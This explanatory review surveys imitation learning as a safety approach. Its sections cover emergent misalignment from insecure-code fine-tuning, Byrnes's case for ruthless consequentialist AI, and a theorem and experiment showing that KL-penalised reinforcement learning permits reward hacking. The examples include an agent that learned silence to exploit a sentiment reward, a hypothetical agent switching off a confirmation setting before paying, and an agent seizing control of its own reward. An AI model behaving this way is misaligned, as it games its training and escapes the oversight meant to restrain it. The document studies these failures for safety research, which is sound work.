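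Christiano and Cohen had argued about this in 2021, in the discussion of Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano said that if the beings decided at random whether to make the attempt, with a 1% chance of trying, the penalty to their program would be only about 7 bits. He said they could also write their message in many places, for example in patterns of star-sized clumps of matter or through a quadrillion cameras. He thought that a rule for reading the program's output was much more likely to pick up one of these than a particular camera on Earth.

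Cohen objected that the beings can't know which part of their universe the predictor reads. In his example, each of 80 instructions might do any of three things, which makes $3^{80}$ possibilities. Guessing the right one would take about 127 bits, however intelligent the beings were. Christiano answered that most of those possibilities would produce nothing useful, and that the beings could cover many of the rest at once. Cohen and Hutter report that they have since struggled to reach clarity with him on the related question of how many bits it takes to specify where the data come from.

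If Christiano is right, even perfect inference from human data could fail, so the objection directly challenges step 4. But a neural network does not predict a travel agent's next click by running simulated universes. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the systems that people will build. Developers of current language-model agents have much less reason to worry about it than about deceptive alignment.

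### Copying the wrong character

A learner that imitates human writing can also imitate characters that people invent. The essayist Branwen explored this in a 2022 story. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, a text predictor comes to believe that it is writing the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues it by taking over the world. Branwen thought this was plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

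Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner wouldn't normally form this belief, because people on Earth did write its data. Someone could induce the belief deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, but the learner would still be imitating a human author. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, and the plans they write for villains work only in the story.

This reply doesn't cover crimes that human authors do understand. A character in a novel can write a convincing fraudulent email, and an agent playing that character could send it. So it matters how easily training can change the character a model plays.

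Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small amount of training can make a model misaligned outside the task it was trained on. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a set of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

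In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the cause. One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who competently writes insecure code without saying so is probably malicious, and a model that imitates such a person will be malicious on other subjects too.

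The 2026 paper on personas offers support for something like this. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) that existed before the fine-tuning. Keeping these directions out of the activations during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced the misalignment without any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work which found that separately fine-tuned models share similar directions.

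Two models with the same rate of bad answers on Betley and colleagues' eight questions can misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer who looked only at that rate could choose the wrong remedy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It includes models fine-tuned on harmless data for comparison and filters out answers that fall within the subject of the fine-tuning.

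These results bear mainly on step 4. The fine-tuned model learned to imitate its examples, but the examples didn't determine what it would do on other tasks, where it did things much worse than writing bad code. The results also make step 2 depend on whom the learner imitates. Most people would reject human extinction, but there is also writing by the few who wouldn't. Still, answering questions offensively is much less serious than seizing control, and most of the answers were not misaligned. The models also don't appear to have acquired an inhuman goal, since people do praise dictators and recommend crimes.

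The control experiment is the most useful part for developers who train agents on demonstrations. Models learned different lessons from the same actions depending on the stated purpose, which screen recordings usually leave out. If a travel agent keeps choosing a more expensive hotel because it has step-free access, a model that sees only her clicks could take her for someone who overcharges customers. The effect may not be as strong as with insecure code, but recording her reasons would be a sensible precaution.

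### When the learner cannot match the person

Even with good demonstrators, a learner may be physically or mentally unable to do what they do. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

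The person wants the robot to stack the blocks, even if slowly, but by many natural measures the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The KL divergence of its behaviour from the person's is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite. An observer trying to tell the two apart would also recognise the robot immediately if it stacked slowly.

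Christiano accepts that a perfect copycat would have a simple and robust safety property, since it would never do anything its user wouldn't do. A learner that can't copy its user perfectly lacks this property, and the blocks example shows that users wouldn't always want the property anyway. Such a learner's behavior depends on how training measures closeness. This weakens step 4, because the learner's closest possible copy of a person may still differ a lot from that person.

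The obvious alternative is to have the learner maximise something, such as a human rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. But maximisation has dangers of its own, so Christiano looked for a way to repair imitation. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed that the person should also try to imitate the machine. His scheme is a game with three players:

- **Hugh**, a person, always completes the task, and does it in a way that makes him look like Arthur.
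- **Arthur**, the AI system in training, tries to look like Hugh.
- **Eva**, another AI system, tries to guess which of them produced each attempt. She gets 1 point if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, and Arthur gets the opposite.

In the block example, Hugh would slow down until he took ten seconds. Arthur could then imitate a successful attempt, and Eva would catch him if he knocked the blocks over, because Hugh never does. WebGPT's developers did something similar on a small scale by having people browse with nearly the same information and commands as the model, but their setup had no equivalent of Eva.

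The argument is that Arthur, the imitator, never tries to achieve anything in the world. Only Hugh, the person he imitates, chooses actions for their consequences, and Hugh would be very unlikely to choose a catastrophic one. If Eva, who tries to tell the two apart, can recognise a catastrophe, Arthur gains nothing by causing one, because she would know the action was his.

The method can teach Arthur a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move, even though both can. Hugh also has to understand what gives him away to Eva, and she and Arthur have to stay roughly equal in ability for training to work. Once Arthur is in use, most of his actions would go ahead without review. Now and then the system would pause to let Hugh choose an action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva would compare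 the two. Christiano offered this as a proposal, and expected that going beyond the abilities Hugh and Arthur share would take further steps that he was less sure about.

### What pure imitation gives up

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, accepts much of the case for imitators but doubts that developers will be content with them. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, said that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. His illustration, with figures he describes as partly made up, is a model's chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof:

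| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After pretraining on human text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first row and the last. Measured by the number of finished proofs, however, almost all the improvement comes after pretraining, when later training raises the success rate from one in a thousand to nearly one in three. The illustration therefore supports the view that imitation makes the skill possible, but it doesn't show that later training matters little for what the model does.

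Byrnes thinks that a model learns decent behaviour along with the skills it imitates, since people who write kindly are not usually planning to betray someone. Training on human feedback then favours kind behaviour, but it can't distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that the model would drop when it could gain by doing so. Training on checkable problems rewards success however the model achieves it, and he expects this to favour insincere kindness. He also acknowledges that language models don't always generalise as people would, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave.

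In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that the only practical ways for an AI system to accomplish difficult things are to imitate skilled people or to search for actions that achieve its goals. He calls the second approach consequentialism and expects it to produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He thinks language models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond what people already know, so developers will turn to another kind of system. If developers do find a way to take language models that far, he thinks it will have to be by adding consequentialism. In either case, imitation would no longer be a reason to expect the system to be safe.

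Byrnes thinks imitation is so limited because it copies what people know but not how they learn. His *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) describes a model that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds. The developers then freeze the model's parameters and have it continue. It may play as well as the program did at some point in training. But to keep improving as the program would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's parameters without changing any of its own.

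Byrnes makes the same point with linear algebra. If developers removed every trace of the subject from a model's training data, then gave it the textbooks to read while it worked, he predicts that it could not answer difficult new questions, because each concept builds on others and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work them all out before it writes the next token. A person could learn the subject from the same books over weeks, because her brain would change as she read. Nobody had run the experiment on a model when he wrote.

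One commenter replied that a model's own notes get around the limit. Each token it writes carries a result from its last layer back to its first, so a long chain of notes allows many more steps of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that it can easily use later. Byrnes answered that notes are just like more pages of a textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch at every token. The commenter still thought some useful set of notes might exist, and added that automating AI research might not require many new concepts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory and notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

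Another reply accepts that learning has to aim at results but denies that this makes a system ruthless. People pursue goals for years and invent new fields, and most of them keep their social instincts. A sufficiently good imitator of people might therefore learn the way they do and stay decent. Byrnes answers that a system working alone for a very long time needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks it can judge them only by their results, and that everything it learned from human text would gradually be diluted.

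This last exchange seems to matter most to the argument. Byrnes argues persuasively that new learning needs some test of success, but that test can include whether people would approve of the methods as well as whether they worked. Human institutions apply such tests to scientists, though imperfectly. It is much less clear whether developers could do the same for a system that learns faster than they can follow.

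Cohen and Hutter don't claim that an imitator stays safe once its developers train it to pursue results. They consider advanced agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, and want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. Most developers of language-model agents build something in between. They start with an imitator and apply reinforcement learning, penalising departures from the original imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this penalty can fail as a safeguard.

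## Reinforcement learning held close to an imitator

To hold reinforcement learning close to an imitator, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $\pi$ the new policy and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

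where $\beta$ sets the price of departing. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually give the reward at the end of the response but charge the penalty token by token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities.

The penalty is used because the reward is always somewhat inaccurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained. Without it, training can settle on a few responses that score highly only because the reward model misjudges them, a form of reward hacking.

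Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best policy, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Reinforcement learning multiplies the imitator's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reward counts finished bookings, so a travel assistant earns 1 point if it pays immediately and 0 if it stops to ask the user. The imitator pays immediately 1% of the time.

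| $\beta$ | Factor for paying at once | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

If the imitator had given paying at once a probability of exactly zero, no reward could have raised that probability. But language models give nearly every token some probability, so an action's probability is rarely exactly zero.

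### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Cohen and colleagues start with an example in which a trusted person's coin never lands heads, while an imitator's coin lands heads with a small probability, say 1%. Behaviour cloning reduces the divergence of the person from the imitator, which here is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitator is very good by the usual measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does.

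Reinforcement learning can also raise the probability of the rare action from 1% to 100%. The divergence from the imitator is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Suppose the action is switching off the setting that makes the assistant ask before paying. If the policy then behaves just as the imitator would with the setting off, the divergence doesn't grow any further. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, it is less than 0.005 nats per token, which a developer could easily overlook. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the per-token average.

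Raising $\beta$ makes this less likely, but it also weakens useful learning. If the act brings one extra point at each of the next 500 steps, $\beta$ has to be about 109 just to bring its probability down to one half. With $\beta$ that high, an honest improvement worth one point would become less than 1% more likely relative to the alternatives, so the assistant would learn almost nothing else.

### Theorem 1

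The coin example shows that the penalty can fail, and the main theorem shows that this can happen even with an ideal imitator. That imitator, $\xi$, applies Solomonoff induction to records of trusted people, so each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight.

Let $U$ be a utility function, which scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time after history $h$, and let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any target $v$ below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy $\pi$ that scores more than $v$ and satisfies

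$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big),$$

where $d$ is a constant. The expected score uses $\xi$'s own predictions of how the world responds. (The paper prints $\Delta/\log 2$, which is a looser bound than its proof gives.)

In words, when something new but easy to describe happens, an agent can switch to pursuing its reward almost perfectly for a small, limited penalty. The limit doesn't depend on how the trusted people behaved or on how long the agent carries on afterwards. The proof has five steps:

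1. A short program can search for a policy that scores more than $v$. Call the policy it finds $\pi_v$.
2. For every program that models the people, there is another that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then follows $\pi_v$.
3. The second program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer than the first, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large.
4. The two made identical predictions before $E$, so no amount of data could have changed their relative weights.
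5. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight therefore expects $\pi_v$. The imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that $\pi_v$ gives it, so the divergence is at most $\Delta\ln 2$.

If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the penalty would be at most 69 nats over the agent's lifetime. Cohen and colleagues don't estimate $\Delta$, but they say that $d$ is small and that adding up rewards takes a very short program. The last term is the hardest to judge, but $v$ can be adjusted so that $v\,\xi(h)$ is a simple number. The agent can also imitate people while it waits for a suitable event, without using any of its budget.

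More demonstrations can shrink $\Delta$ only indirectly, by using up simple events, since an event in the records is no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this, they compare the simplest event that was new to someone in the past month with the simplest that was new in their second month of life.

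The proof of this second result relies on some time steps being easier to describe than others. Step 1,000,000, for example, is easier to describe than step 837,214. There is always another round number ahead, but the agent may not run long enough to reach it. For a real agent, the argument therefore depends on how often simple new events occur in practice. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

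Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Even when the imitation is perfect, a policy limited this way raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. It could move 1% of its probability to something the person never does and be at a distance of only 1%, whereas the KL divergence would be infinite.

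The theorem is alarming, and a weak penalty matters, only if some policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of how people reward it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was close to the best available at the time but is weak by 2026 standards. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model played the student. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

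An ordinary fixed penalty didn't work well, because either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more rewards. It used much of its budget on the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little of the budget, because Mixtral already gave a high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time.

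GPT-3.5-turbo, which compared the transcripts, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. When the team retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budgets, the 10-nat agent produced empty turns about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior diverged more from that of real people than from that of the imitator.

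The experiment had only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned enough. The reward was also unusually easy to exploit, and averaging it over replies instead of adding it up would have removed the advantage of short, empty turns. The researchers confirmed that an optimiser can use a small budget to steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would be unlikely to follow. They acknowledge that they didn't confirm that policies are simple *because* they are nearly optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons.

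### Overconfident imitators and weak optimisers

Theorem 1 assumes an imitator that still treats many actions as possible in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks can do the opposite. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied imitators for simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. Away from the demonstrations, where the network's predictions should have been least certain, the spread of its predicted actions fell almost to zero. The penalty then became very large and pulled the new policy towards the imitator's poor predictions, which made learning slow and unstable.

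For such an imitator, the penalty is too strict in new situations rather than too weak. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations, and the new policies did much better. But Theorem 1 relies on this same uncertainty, so an imitator that makes reinforcement learning work well may be worse at restraining it.

The theorem's assumption is more plausible for language models, which choose among tokens, than for models that predict a joint angle with a spread around it. Mixtral also gave some probability to the teacher staying silent, which supports the assumption, although one model in one task is weak evidence.

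The theorem also guarantees only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. The agent would have to recognise a suitable event and have a plan ready for it. Cohen and colleagues thought that both the imitator and the training in their experiment were too weak to show the full failure. Because the danger grows with the optimiser's ability, a safety test on a weaker agent could miss it.

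### What developers do with the penalty

Recent training recipes vary a lot in the strength of the penalty, and some have none. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the imitator and the new policy wouldn't both fit in the memory of the two processors used. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength depends on the subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

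*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the KL penalty to keep training stable, but periodically replaces the imitator with a recent copy of the policy in training. If each round runs to its optimum with the same reward, two rounds at $\beta=0.2$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$. In the booking example, the probability of paying at once would rise from 1% to 60% in the first round and to 99.6% in the second. The agent would stay close to its current reference policy throughout but end up far from the original imitator. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), some experiments start from scratch, so the penalty only keeps the policy close to a snapshot of itself from training. A reported KL penalty therefore may not mean that the model was kept close to people.

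Most researchers who study the penalty measure its effect on ability. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing it barely changed accuracy in mathematics, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable effect on training agents for tasks with many turns. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later declined and it did worse on general tests.

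In *Where to Look* (2026), an agent must move to a given viewpoint and stop there. Its success rate was 24.8% after imitation. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 15.0% with a stronger penalty ($\beta=0.05$) and to 9.4% with a weaker one ($\beta=0.01$), and the agent also got worse at judging when to stop.

The evidence on reward hacking is less favourable to the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies to score well with a language-model judge, both without the penalty and with it at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every strength. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate.

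A penalty also preserves the imitator's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which a flawed checker accepts some cheating answers as well as correct ones. In one setting, reinforcement learning made cheating rarer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back to the imitator's mix of answers.

These experiments suggest that the usual penalty is an unreliable defence against ordinary reward hacking, though none of them tests the sudden switch that Theorem 1 describes. A similar penalty did help agents play the board game Diplomacy well with people.

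### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but changing the imitator. Their replacement comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers several models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the person to choose with whatever probability is left over. Suppose three models fit a travel agent's records, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%:

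| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the direct flight | 70% | 60% | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Offer the flight with a stopover | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Pay without asking | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the travel agent | – | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so the penalty for paying without asking is 4.6 nats. The cautious imitator gives that action zero probability, which makes the penalty infinite.

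A parameter $\alpha$ decides which models count. A model counts if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it. If the person's true policy $\mu$ is among them, the cautious imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action more probability than the person does. For every policy $\pi$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

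so the penalty is at least as strict as if the developers could compare the policy with the person directly. The true policy stays among the models with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times its starting weight. If describing the person took 100 bits and $\delta$ were 0.01, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $8\times10^{-33}$. The imitator would then take very unlikely models seriously and might ask often.

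Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. This allows many questions. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies the bound and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

The toy example is a travel agency. The imitator chooses restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. It starts with about half a million possible models of the employee it copies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a restaurant in three of every eight steps, so she handled about 4% of the recommendations. That is a modest amount of work, but the starting models included the true one, which nobody could guarantee with a real employee.

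Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a language model. Several separately trained models could replace the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The agent also needs a person available or permission to do nothing, and the cautious imitator still allows the person's bad habits.

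### Stopping when the environment changes

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses disagreement in a similar way for a learner that may stop partway through a task. The environment may respond differently from the one in the learner's demonstrations, as when a booking site changes its checkout page. The learner has full demonstrations from the old environment, but from the new one it has recordings only of the situations the expert reached, not of her actions. It should rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

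In the simplest version, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, finds the policies that match every demonstration, picks one to act, and uses a few of the others as validators. The learner stops as soon as a validator would act differently. The number of validators needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the $K$ validators and the expert's policy were $K+1$ random draws from the same set, the expert's policy would be the first to differ from the learner's at most one time in $K+1$. A game-theoretic argument extends this bound to an expert whose policy isn't a random draw.

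With a million candidate policies, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, about 1,400 trajectories from each environment would keep both the stopping rate and the relative extra cost near 10%. If the expert's choices vary, as people's do, the proven bound for the same target is about 19 million demonstrations and 1.9 million recordings from the new environment. Goel and colleagues don't know whether a better method could work with far fewer.

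They tested an approximate version on a simulated moon lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 recordings in wind. With a suitable threshold, the learner handed over control often in the wind and almost never in still air.

SeqRejectron needs recordings of the expert in the new environment before the learner acts there, so it suits a checkout page that the travel agent has already used. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator can encounter a new page before she has used it and ask her about it, so it better fits the unprecedented events in Theorem 1.

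SeqRejectron also isn't designed to restrain an optimiser. When behaviour varies, it adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and each validator, and stops when the total passes a threshold, which was 2 in one of the lander tests. If a validator gives zero probability to an action that the learner gives 1%, and they otherwise agree, that step adds only 0.005, so it would take about 400 such steps to reach the threshold. That may be acceptable for an imitator that takes the action 1% of the time, but reinforcement learning could make the action certain while the stopping rule still compared the validators with the original imitator.

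## Diplomacy agents trained by self-play and human games

In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta built a series of agents for the board game Diplomacy. Some copied people, some learned only by playing against themselves, and the most successful did both, with a KL penalty that kept self-play close to human play. The agents make a good comparison of these methods because they all played the same game and several played against people, though they are small and old by current standards.

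### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and a player who gets 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players first negotiate privately in pairs, and nothing they promise is binding. Then they all write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time.

A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. A lone unit usually can't push another out, so players need each other's support to advance. If Italy supports an Austrian army's move into Bohemia but Austria sends the army elsewhere, Italy has wasted its order.

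Many games end in a draw. Under the scoring rule Meta mostly used, a player with $C_i$ centres then gets a share of

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, which is the baseline for the scores below.

Researchers first worked on "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Even this version is hard for a computer, since a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders on a turn.

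### Copying human players

A policy cloned from human games makes recognisably human moves but plays badly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested one in a pool of eight Diplomacy agents in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, and its average score was 7.9%. Another agent used the same policy only to suggest moves, then searched for the best of them, and averaged 31.3%.

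They found a clue to the reason in chess. Maia is a set of chess models trained to imitate online players at different levels. The models that copy the weakest players seem to play better than those players, probably because individual mistakes average out. But the model that copies players rated 1900–1999 appears to play worse than they do, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think. Strong players look ahead, which a record of their moves doesn't show. After Jacob and colleagues added search, the models predicted more human moves correctly, with a larger improvement for the strong players (53.2% to 54.3%) than for the weakest (51.1% to 51.3%).

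### Self-play from nothing

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach and trained an agent called DORA without any human games. DORA began with two untrained networks, one to propose orders and one to estimate each player's eventual score from a position. On each turn of a practice game, the program took a small set of candidate orders for every player, looked one turn ahead, and searched for an approximate equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no player would gain by changing only their own. The program played those policies and trained both networks on the results.

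In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. It averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. Theory predicts something like this, because self-play in a balanced zero-sum game can in principle find a policy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time, so DORA hadn't found such a policy.

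The results were quite different with seven players, where one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, combines a cloned human policy with search. The "human start" agent learned by self-play like DORA, but it started with networks trained on human games and kept taking its candidate moves from the cloned policy during self-play.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
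|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was almost unbeatable among its own copies but below average among agents that played like people. The last two rows compare two training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and neither DORA could compete when placed among copies of the other. So unexpected mistakes by human-like agents can't fully explain why DORA did poorly among them.

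### Conventions that partners don't share

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the results to conventions. When two allies attack a third player, one has to move and the other has to support the move. Either ally can take either role, as long as both expect the same arrangement. Self-play settles on one arrangement more or less by accident, and the agent never learns in training that other players might have settled on the other.

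The same problem appears in a cooperative cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, let them cook, and serve the soup. Each soup earns both cooks the same 20 points.

They started from the idea that a partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. In one of their examples, an agent in a competitive game expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it expects to reach 8 points with its partner's help but gets 1 when the partner does something else.

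Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and used behaviour cloning to train one model of human play on each half. An agent then learned by reinforcement learning to cook with the first model, which behaved roughly like a person. The second model stood in for a new person at test time. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves, but with the second model they struggled to match even a plain behaviour-cloned agent. The agent that had practised with the first model did much better than either.

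The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with a human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better self-play agent in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect it was smaller because people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated human partner couldn't do.

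The habits were quite trivial. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction for a given part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The cloned partner may have made the agent more adaptable just by being more erratic, as any erratic partner would have. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Later work gives this explanation some support, since training with varied artificial partners can also help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on a range of conventions played the ring kitchen with 25 people. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely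 significant ($p=0.045$).

An agent that has practised with many different partners can still fail with a person who wants something other than the reward, which matters for alignment. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners had all tried to score well, though in different ways. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

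### Self-play held close to human play

Jacob and colleagues' solution for Diplomacy is a planning method called piKL. It supposes that every player wants a high score but also pays a penalty for departing from human habits. Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s expected score when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, and let $\tau_i$ be the cloned human policy, called the anchor. Player $i$ then maximises

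$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i).$$

If the other players' behaviour were fixed, the best policy would, like the penalised travel assistant's, multiply each action's probability under the anchor by a factor proportional to $e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q_i(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$. In Diplomacy, though, a change in Austria's policy changes which move is best for Italy, and vice versa. piKL therefore repeats the calculation many times, each time responding to the average of the others' earlier policies, until the predictions settle.

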